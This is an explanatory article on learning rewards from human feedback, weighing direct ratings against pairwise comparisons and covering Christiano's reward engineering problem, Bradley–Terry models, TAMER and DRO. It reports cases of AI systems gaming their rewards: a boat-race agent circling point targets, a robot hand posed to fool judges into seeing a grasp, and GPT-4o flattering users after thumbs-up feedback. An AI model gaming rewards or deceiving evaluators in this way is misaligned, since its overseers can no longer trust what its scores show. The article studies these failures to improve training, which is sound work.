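# Learning a reward from human feedback: comparisons versus direct scores

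## Tasks that come without a reward

Learning a reward from human feedback is a way to train a machine learning system on tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarising an article well. People judge a sample of the system's outputs, a second system learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions guide the training of the first. People can give each output a number, or compare several outputs and say which are better. OpenAI used comparisons to build InstructGPT, a language model from 2022, and most later developers have done the same.

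### Policies and rewards

The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A system, usually called the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. The agent's policy determines the next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history (every past action and observation) to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, the history is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is roughly the next word.

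In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward, a single number, at each step. Training changes the policy to make the rewards large over time, so actions that tend to lead to high reward become more probable. The quantity to maximise is often a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a little below 1 so that earlier rewards count for more. The reward is therefore the designers' main way to tell the system what they want. *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Abel and Herrmann (2025), quotes a strong claim called the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, someone still has to find a reward that expresses the goal.

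In games, a program can easily read off the reward millions of times, because an Atari game keeps a score and a match of Go or StarCraft II ends with a winner. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that most research assumes a meaningful reward is available at every moment in any environment, and that a person has usually programmed this reward by hand. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment needs a new reward function before learning can start.

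Tasks outside games usually don't come with a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to see which function of pixels and joint angles would distinguish a clean table from one with crumbs pushed under a plate.

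A backflip poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anyone can recognise one in a short clip, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers needed two hours to write a reward for a simulated robot to do it. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, its backward speed and a term for the movement of its joints. The robot did flip, though much less elegantly than one that had learned from people's judgements. A simple program can count the words in a summary, or check how many of them also occur in the article, but neither count shows whether the summary conveys the article's main point.

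### Why a hand-written substitute goes wrong

Designers who lack the right reward can use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and usually rises with what they want. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points earned during the race. The system learned to circle targets that gave points, and it never finished the course. In all the ways of racing that the designers had thought of, earning points had gone together with making progress. But a system tries many more behaviours during training, which reinforces those that score highest on the proxy, even when they don't achieve the designers' aim.

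Measures that researchers use every day have the same problem. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, scores a translation by its overlap with reference translations. Leike and colleagues call BLEU and the common measures of image quality poor proxies that produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. A measure can therefore be good enough for ranking ordinary systems and still be a bad training objective.

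*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) traces the trouble to how people write rewards. A designer thinks of some training situations and makes sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. In a situation the designer never considered, such as a new type of terrain, the same reward can lead to unwanted behaviour. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind, and planning cautiously elsewhere. This can limit the damage when the written reward is a bad proxy for what the designer wanted, but someone must still write an informative reward.

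Another suggestion is to use existing real-world measurements as the reward. A passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* lists dozens, including profit, exam results, health metrics and energy consumption. Some tasks have a good signal like this. But exam results are an imperfect proxy for learning, much as points were for finishing the boat race, and there is no obvious quantity to measure for a summary.

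### The reward engineering problem

Paul Christiano, first author of the paper with the table-cleaning robot, has described this difficulty in general terms. He calls it the reward engineering problem, following Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014).

Suppose we are training an agent A. In each episode, A interacts with an environment and produces a transcript τ, a record of what happened. An evaluation process then turns τ into a reward r between 0 and 1, and training pushes A to increase r. To make the problem manageable, Christiano assumes that the designers also have access to an overseer H, who is smarter than A and makes good decisions. They can consult H as often as they like and use any other tools they have. The problem is to design the evaluation so that A maximizes its reward by making good decisions.

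The assumption about H is generous, and so is the unlimited budget. Christiano grants that the evaluation may be far too expensive to run, and that a working system would need further methods, such as a way to learn when only some episodes receive a reward. His point is that the problem stays hard even on these terms. He knows of three basic approaches:

- Direct supervision: H looks at what A did and estimates how good it was, and A trains to maximise that estimate.
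- Imitation learning: H performs the task many times, and A trains to produce transcripts that look like H's.
- Inverse reinforcement learning: H performs the task, a program infers which reward H appears to be maximising, and A trains on the inferred reward.

Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning both start from demonstrations, and Christiano uses a tower of blocks to show how demonstrations can fail. A human stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The learner is clumsier, and its tower falls every time it stacks quickly, so it should stack slowly. But the human never stacks slowly, so a learner that imitates has no slow stacking to copy. It will more likely stack quickly and fail, because that at least resembles what the human does 1% of the time.

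H could deliberately perform at A's level, but that may be harder than the task itself, since H would need to understand in detail what A cannot do. Christiano suggests training a second network to tell H's behaviour from A's and using its output to help H act more like A, though he says he does not know whether this can work. Christiano and colleagues also note that people have trouble demonstrating anything for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

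Inverse reinforcement learning might help, because a reward for standing towers would favour slow stacking even if H had never shown it. But if H always builds a perfect tower quickly, the demonstrations contain no evidence about how to trade one imperfection against another, such as how much speed A should give up for quality, or whether height or stability matters more when the tower can't have both. A weaker builder has to make these choices. The designers could ask H about them, but they would then need a model of how H's answers relate to H's goals. Christiano considers it a more serious objection that a learned function that scores A's transcripts does the same job as a direct supervisor and has all the same difficulties. Unless someone can get round this, he finds direct supervision more promising than inverse reinforcement learning.

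Leike and colleagues argue for having people judge behaviour because they assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. The judge also doesn't need to work out which of a thousand earlier movements made the flip succeed, because the learning algorithm does that. A demonstrator, by contrast, has to know nearly the best way to act, and a system that follows demonstrations will seldom do much better than the people who gave them. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think evaluating is again easier than producing once the person also asks for an explanation.

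### A few judgements for many episodes

One practical problem with direct supervision is that people are slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a catalogue of ways that machine learning can cause accidents, distinguishes objectives that are wrong from objectives that take too many resources to evaluate frequently. Human judgement has the second problem even when it is correct. Modern reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that the amount of feedback must fall by several orders of magnitude before training with human feedback becomes practical.

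An early page by Christiano, Arbital's *Reward engineering*, proposes training a learner to predict human judgements and using its predictions in place of the real ones. The learner is now called a reward model. The policy produces outputs, and people judge a small share of them. The reward model learns to fit those judgements, then assigns a reward to every output, including those nobody has looked at. The policy trains on these rewards, its outputs change, and people judge some of the new ones. For the backflip, OpenAI needed about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

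Keeping the reward model separate from the policy has other uses. When the system misbehaves, its developers can ask whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to optimize a correct reward. They can also reuse the same reward model with a better learning algorithm.

The drawback is that training now depends on how well the reward model generalises. In *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), people reviewed only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. When the feedback stopped early in training, the agent kept exploring and reached situations that no human judgements covered, where the reward model's estimates were sometimes much too high. In Pong, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly without winning or losing a point. This is the same problem as in the boat race, but with a learned proxy instead of a written one. An advantage of the learned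 proxy is that people who notice the odd behaviour can judge it unfavourably, and the reward model can learn from that.

### Two ways of asking

People can judge outputs by rating them or comparing them. A rating is a number or grade for a single output, such as 5 out of 7 for a summary. A comparison is a judgement that one output is better than another. Either can be used to train a reward model, which then supplies the reward. With ratings, training moves the model's reward for an output towards the number the person gave. A comparison provides no target number, so training pushes the model's reward for the preferred output above its reward for the other.

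Comparisons and direct scores are both forms of direct supervision. Christiano mentions comparison only briefly, as a variant in which a human looks at two behaviours instead of evaluating one on its own. The main weakness he finds in direct supervision applies to both.

His example is an agent asked to draw a picture in a setting where originality matters a great deal. The agent copies an existing picture and modifies it a little. It needed only one picture to do this, but H would have to consider every existing picture to detect the copying. Judging is harder than doing here, the reverse of what Leike and colleagues assume for most tasks, and H's greater intelligence does not help much. Direct supervision works when H is better informed than A about what is good, because A then earns a high verdict by doing good work. But the computation that produced an action contains evidence about it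 that H may never see.

Switching from ratings to comparisons does not give judges the evidence they are missing. A judge who rates the copied picture will give it a high score, and a judge who compares it with a clumsier but original drawing will prefer the copy. The comparison would reveal the copying only if the other picture happened to be the source. OpenAI had a similar problem with judges who compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

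More generally, Christiano proposes to let H see how A arrived at its action. This is straightforward if A's program records which painting it used, but much harder if the painting is stored somewhere in the network's weights. Designers could also train A to explain its work, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and the images it learned from. But a frank explanation will sometimes make H judge the picture less favorably, so the reward for a good verdict conflicts with the reward for a useful explanation.

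Whether judges compare outputs or score them directly affects which faults and merits they can notice, how consistently they report them, how much the reward model can learn from each answer, and how much work each answer takes. Which format gives the better reward, and under what conditions?

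## The case for scoring each output directly

A learning algorithm needs a number for each output, and a rating already provides one. With comparisons, researchers must first choose a formula that converts "this one is better" into a reward for each output. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls ratings "point-wise feedback" and describes them as the basic form of feedback. People who have worked with ratings also argue that they convey more information than comparisons, take less effort and suit the way people use finished products.

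### What a rating can express

A rating can show that an output is bad, not just worse than another. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) taught simulated robots to move by having people grade short video clips. They point out that a person who compares two poor clips cannot say "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" From that comparison, the reward model can learn which clip was less bad, but not how far the robot still is from doing the task. Ratings also help when two clips are about equally good. If a person grades both as "good", we know that they are similar and acceptable, whereas "no preference" tells us only that they are similar.

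Direct scoring also lets raters look at one output at a time. White and colleagues tested both methods with 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots they were judging. Each person spent 30 minutes rating one- or two-second clips as good or bad, and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. For a running robot whose clips looked much alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

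These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of ratings. A two-grade scale is about as easy to use as a scale can be, and 8.7 comparisons cover more than 17 clips, so people got through more clips per minute when they compared them. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people chose how many grades to use and reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They made no comparisons, so the study shows that rating robot clips is fairly easy but not that it is easier than comparing them.

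### Feedback from deployed products

A chatbot normally shows its user a single answer, which the user can mark with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe that paid raters are generally the ones who compare pairs of answers, while users can rate single answers on a much larger scale. They also expect comparisons to become harder as language models improve, since two strong answers are difficult to tell apart.

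Meta has tried direct scoring with its own chatbot, whose users can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1 million examples and trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts Meta had seen in live tests.

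The team then used these predictions as a reward, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When hearts had too much weight, it learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The team also counted every answer without a heart as a zero in the training data, although most users who leave no heart have probably expressed no opinion.

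OpenAI had a worse experience in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that in this update the signal and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. Comparisons might not have prevented this, since a user who gives flattery a thumbs-up may also prefer it to a franker answer.

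### Using the rating itself as the reward

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried several ways to learn from eBay users' ratings of translated product titles. The most direct is to use the rating as the reward, so that training makes an output more probable if its rating is high and less probable if it is low.

Training usually subtracts the average rating from each output's rating. If the average is 4 stars, an output with 3 stars gets a reward of −1 and an output with 5 gets +1, so training makes the first less probable and the second more probable. Without the subtraction, both rewards would be positive, and training would make both outputs more probable, though the 3-star output by less. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of past rewards and found this particularly helpful when the rewards were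 noisy.

Companies often have a log of old answers with their ratings and no way to collect ratings for new ones. Richemond and colleagues designed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for this case. Let r be the rating of answer y to prompt x, such as 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. Let π_ref be the language model before this training and π the policy. The policy that best balances high ratings against staying close to π_ref satisfies

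r − V(x) = τ · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here V(x) is a kind of average rating for the original model's answers to the prompt, weighted towards the better ones. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the original model. DRO squares the difference between the two sides for each logged answer and adjusts both π and V to make these squares small.

For example, if τ is 1 and half of the original model's answers to a prompt would get a thumbs up, V(x) is about 0.62, so the policy should make each approved answer about 1.46 times as probable as before and each of the others about 0.54 times as probable. If nine answers in ten would get a thumbs up, an approved answer should become only 1.07 times as probable, because approval on such an easy prompt is weak evidence of quality. DRO did better than KTO, another method that learns from single ratings, in the researchers' tests.

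Neither version needs a reward model, so the policy can't exploit a reward model's mistakes. But training can use only the outputs that people have rated.

### Fitting a reward model to the ratings

A regression reward model extends the ratings to new outputs. The developers collect N outputs, each with a prompt xᵢ, an output yᵢ and a rating hᵢ. A network with adjustable parameters θ computes a reward R_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ) for each, and training adjusts θ to minimise the mean squared error:

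L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [hᵢ − R_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ)]²

If a person rated a summary 5 and the network's reward is 3, the summary adds 4 to the sum of squared errors. It adds only 0.25 if the reward is 4.5. If three people rate the same summary 3, 4 and 5, the error is smallest at a reward of 4, so the network learns the average rating.

A reward model can be only as good as the ratings it learns from. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained one on eBay users' star ratings, its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the users' ratings. The same kind of network reached 0.88 when it learned to predict an automatic translation score, which suggests that the main problem was the ratings, not the network.

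Squared error also treats the grades as evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that such steps have no fixed meaning, and that an output graded 1 is not in any useful sense a fifth as good as one graded 5. Some methods avoid this assumption. White and colleagues treat grades as categories and set the boundaries between them so that the share of clips in each category matches the share the person put there. Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the grades. They take one clip from each grade, rank the clips by predicted reward, and penalise the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade.

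### TAMER

An early system of this type was TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tested it on the video game Tetris, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe it more fully. A trainer watches the agent act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. At every time step, the program does the following:

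1. It checks for a signal from the trainer since the last step and converts the signal to a positive or negative number.
2. If there was a signal, it subtracts the number that its model had predicted and adjusts the model to reduce this error. If there was none, it leaves the model alone, since the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped because the agent is good enough.
3. It predicts the trainer's signal for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

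In the experiments, the prediction was a weighted sum of features of the game. Each weight changed in proportion to the error and to the value of its feature, which amounts to minimising squared error one signal at a time. The agent can continue using the learned model after the trainer leaves.

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent maximises the predicted signal for its next action and ignores later signals. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before approving it. The agent also rarely needs to try actions at random, because if the trainer keeps disapproving of a bad action, its predicted signal will eventually fall below that of another action.

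In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained Tetris agents after two practice runs each. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game, compared with about 5 for one competing method. A version of that method reached about 42 lines but lost that gain by the fifth game. Two methods that learned without a trainer reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the human signals helped the agents improve quickly at first but did not lead to a high final score.

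Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a steep hill. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to judge each action, so the program spread each feedback signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The agents again learned quickly, and the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

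Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, though they did not test this. If so, the same rating can mean different things early and late in training. TAMER's model can adjust because it updates after every signal, but a regression reward model that fits all the ratings together would average over the old and new standards.

### A reward for summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. At the time, developers usually trained summarisers on ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences from a human-written reference summary also occur in the new one. Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE could hardly distinguish good summaries of an article from mediocre ones.

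One summarization study replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings that other researchers had already collected. The dataset contained 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Five people had rated every summary as −1, 0 or 1, and the average served as the target. The best regression reward model had a correlation of 0.487 with human ratings, compared with 0.259 to 0.290 for the versions of ROUGE.

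The researchers also turned the same ratings into comparisons. Five summaries make ten pairs, and in each pair they treated the summary with the higher average rating as the preferred one. A reward model trained on these pairs did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.505, and they used this version to train summarisers. Their results therefore support collecting ratings more than they support fitting a reward model to them by regression.

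In one test, an existing summariser was trained on the learned reward instead of ROUGE. Three readers graded summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3, and the average rose from 1.75 to 2.20 even though the ROUGE scores fell. In another test, five readers gave a different summariser using the learned reward an average of 2.52, against 2.27 for the better of two leading systems. The tests were small, but the training set was also small compared with the roughly 287,000 articles with reference summaries used to train the leading systems.

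### Keeping only the highly rated outputs

The simplest way to learn from ratings is to filter by them. Developers discard every output rated below a threshold, such as 4 stars out of 5, and fine-tune the model to make the remaining outputs more probable, just as they would with examples written by people. This requires no reward model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI fine-tuned some of its language models on outputs that received the top rating.

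Kreutzer and colleagues were surprised that filtering was "very hard to beat", since theory had suggested that it would generalise poorly. In their experiments, users' star ratings were too unreliable to bring significant gains, but a signal based on users' searches and clicks worked. Filtering wastes information, because an output that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one, and the model learns nothing from the bad outputs about what to avoid.

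### Strict and lenient raters

Another weakness of a fixed threshold, which regression shares, is that some raters are stricter than others. A mediocre output scored by a lenient rater may pass while a good one scored by a strict rater fails. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, people used from 4 to 12 grades for the same kind of clip, and some gave certain grades only once.

The usual correction is to standardise each person's ratings. The developers subtract the rater's own mean from each rating, then divide by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely that person's ratings spread around the mean. Suppose that two people rate the same three summaries from 1 to 7:

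| Summary | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Lenient, standardised | Strict, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 7 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The lenient rater's scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.82, and the strict rater's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.63. Before the correction, the lenient rater gives the worst summary a 5, and the strict rater gives the best one a 5. After it, their scores are identical.

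Whitfill and Slocum used half of this correction. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They didn't need to subtract the mean, because an amount of zero already meant the replacement was worth nothing.

Standardisation needs many ratings from each person. If someone gives only two ratings and they differ, they always standardise to −1 and +1, whether they were a 6 and a 7 or a 1 and a 7. More ratings make the estimates of the person's mean and spread more precise. If a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 grades, the typical error in the estimated mean is 0.75 of a grade after four ratings and 0.15 after a hundred.

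Subtracting each rater's mean score also requires that raters judge comparable outputs. If one person sees only summaries from a good system and another sees only summaries from a bad one, the subtraction erases the real difference between the systems. Developers can prevent this by assigning outputs at random or by giving everyone some of the same ones. The correction still depends on each person's standards staying the same over time, and it can't remove random inconsistency in their scoring.

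Standardising each rater's scores also loses part of what made ratings attractive, because a standardised score shows that an output is better than what that rater usually sees, but not whether it is good. Standardising is also of little use for product feedback, where ratings are easiest to collect, because a single thumbs up is not enough to estimate a user's mean or spread.

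## The case for comparing outputs

Standardising ratings works only if each person has given many of them. Comparisons don't need this correction, because one person judges both outputs and says only which is better. They do need a formula to turn the answers into rewards, which psychologists and statisticians had developed long before anyone used it to train robots.

### Judging without a scale

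Two teachers who count the mistakes on a spelling test will arrive at the same mark. Raters scoring a summary have no such standard, so each has to decide what deserves a 6 out of 7, and two raters may decide differently. To choose the better of two summaries, a rater still needs some idea of what makes a summary good but doesn't need a scale.

Suppose two raters both think summary A is slightly better than summary B. The first is lenient and would give A a 6 and B a 5. The second is strict and would give A a 4 and B a 3. If the first rater rates only B and the second rates only A, B gets a 5 and A gets a 4. A regression reward model trained on these two ratings will score B higher, although neither rater thinks B is better. Either rater would have chosen A if asked to compare the two summaries.

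To see why, treat a rating as the quality of the output, q, plus an offset b for the rater's leniency. When the strict rater (b₂) scores A and the lenient one (b₁) scores B, the difference between the two ratings is

(q_A + b₂) − (q_B + b₁) = (q_A − q_B) + (b₂ − b₁)

Here the quality gap is 1 and the offset gap is −2, so A's score is lower by 1. When the same person judges both outputs, the two offsets are equal and cancel. A comparison is also unaffected if the rater uses only the top of the scale, or only its two ends, as long as they would still give better outputs higher grades.

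Averaging would eventually correct the ratings. If the developers assign summaries at random, A leads by 3 when the lenient rater scores it and trails by 1 when the lenient rater scores B, so its average lead is the correct 1. But they must pay for enough ratings to average out an error twice as large as the difference they want to measure. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes the same problem with two conference reviewers who each score a different paper. One common response is to keep only the ranking that a person's scores imply, or to ask for a ranking instead of scores.

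One person's offset can also change over time. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers' standards rise during a session, but a trainer whose standards have risen can still tell which of two clips is better.

Even a single, consistent judge may have no good way to choose a number. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give the example of a simulated cancer treatment in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. No benefit should outweigh the patient's death, but the usual algorithms can't handle an infinitely negative reward, so someone has to pick a finite one. Zhao and colleagues, who studied this problem, chose −60. A doctor who compares two courses of treatment doesn't have to pick a number.

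In their survey, Wirth and colleagues accept that ratings contain more information than comparisons, since developers can always turn one person's ratings into comparisons but can't recover the ratings from comparisons alone. They doubt, however, whether people can convey the extra information reliably. If the difference between a 5 and a 6 is mostly chance, developers lose little by asking only for comparisons.

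Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) also argue for comparisons in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, for robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours. People find it hard to judge a single movement by such a robot, and more natural to say which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer, because they can see how each one turned out. This is partly an argument for showing people longer stretches of behaviour, which they could also rate one at a time.

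### Measuring distance by disagreement

A single comparison shows which of two items ranks higher, but not by how much. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone showed how to estimate that difference from how inconsistent people's answers are. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings.

He assumed that the same specimen looks better on some occasions than on others. Its perceived quality varies around a typical value S, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An observer who compares two specimens picks whichever looks better at that moment. If their typical values are far apart, the better one nearly always wins. If they are close, chance variation often reverses the order, and the answers split more evenly. The share of answers in favour of A therefore measures its distance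 from B:

S_A − S_B = z · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with this share of the area to its left, and r is the correlation between the two specimens' variations within one judgement. In the simplest version, r is zero and every specimen has the same σ, which becomes the unit of the scale. If an observer prefers A in 76% of comparisons, z is about 0.71 and A lies 1 unit above B.

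Side-by-side judgements are more dependable when the correlation r is positive. Thurstone noted that this happens when an observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens. If r were 0.5, the same distance of 1 unit would lead the observer to choose A 84% of the time instead of 76%, because the effect of the mood partly cancels. Contrast can have the opposite effect, as a very fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse and so exaggerate the difference. He expected this contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting, and thought it safe to set r to zero for them.

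He derived the law for one observer who repeats each comparison many times. He thought it would also hold for a group in which each person compares each pair once, unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Developers who pool the answers of many raters rely on this second version. If half the raters love short summaries and half hate them, their votes between a short summary and a long one will split evenly, just as they would if everyone found the two hard to choose between.

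### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a model with a simpler formula, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s for scoring tournaments. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that A wins against B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A ≻ B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. A reward can be negative, so to use the model for rewards we write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is now the reward. This gives

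P(A ≻ B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) leaves

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability now depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't show whether an output is good in absolute terms. After rescaling, the curve has nearly the same shape as Thurstone's. The Elo system in chess uses the same curve to predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

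Rearranging the formula shows that the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln[P / (1 − P)]. Because reward gaps add, the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A modest number of comparisons can therefore put many outputs on a single scale.

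The prediction can be wrong. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce these circular preferences. If the three preferences are equally strong, the model fits them best by giving all three outputs the same reward. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists circular preferences among several ways people depart from the theory behind a single reward. People's preferences also drift over time and depend on how the question is framed.

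### Fitting rewards to comparisons

A reward model for comparisons can be the same kind of network as a regression reward model, with one number as its output. It computes a reward for each output separately, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a probability. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, in which y_w is the preferred output and y_l the other, the loss is

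L(θ) = −ln P(y_w ≻ y_l) = ln(1 + e^−[R_θ(x, y_w) − R_θ(x, y_l)])

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the person actually chose:

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Predicted chance that people prefer A | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
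| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each training step pushes the preferred output's reward up and the other's down with equal force. The force is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the model gives A a probability of 0.88, so the force is 0.12 if the person chooses A and 0.88 if they choose B.

Disagreement among people keeps the rewards from spreading too far apart. If seven of ten people prefer A to B, the total loss is smallest when the model predicts a 70% chance that A is preferred, which means a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten prefer A, widening the gap keeps reducing the loss, and only other comparisons or limits on the network's weights will stop it from growing. Although nobody scores the difference directly, the model learns how much better A is from how often people choose it.

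Lambert reports that even when raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, developers usually reduce the data to a chosen and a rejected answer for this loss, and keep any ratings separately.

### What should people compare?

Researchers working on robots and games developed preference-based reinforcement learning before comparisons became common for language models. Their studies differed in how much behaviour a person had to judge at once.

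The smallest unit a person can compare is a single action. They might say that in a given position, turning left is better than turning right. Wirth and colleagues consider this demanding, because the person has to foresee where each action will lead. In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues made this easier by letting a known policy continue from each action, so that the judgement could be based on sample outcomes. Their program then learned to predict which action in each pair was better in a given state, and took the action that was preferred in the most pairs.

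At the other extreme, people can compare whole runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where an expert knows what the swarm should do together but can't write a reward for an individual robot or demonstrate its part. The robot shows a new behaviour, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in various states, and looks for weights on those states that reproduce the expert's rankings. It chooses the next behaviour to show by estimating, for each possible answer, how good the better of the two behaviours would be. About two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small tasks, driving a car up a hill and treating a simulated cancer.

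*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) proposed comparing short clips instead. The expert sees two clips that start from the same state and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. In a bicycle simulation, each clip lasted a few seconds. Like Thurstone, Wilson and colleagues used a bell curve to model mistakes, so the expert is more likely to err when the clips are hard to tell apart. They found that choosing informative pairs could be much more efficient than choosing pairs at random. But their expert was a program that knew the target behaviour, so the experiments didn't test how well people could answer the questions.

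### Human preferences over short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended this approach to deep neural networks, harder tasks and answers from real people. The policy and the reward model trained simultaneously while people compared clips of the policy's latest behaviour. Because the clips were so short, the experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time.

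Each clip lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. With shorter clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. For longer clips, judging time rose roughly in line with length, and each clip gave the reward model more information in total but less per frame. A person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't judge.

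The reward model predicted a reward for every moment, and the program summed these over each clip before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. The comparisons didn't record which moment had decided the choice, so the model had to learn this from many comparisons in which different things went right or wrong.

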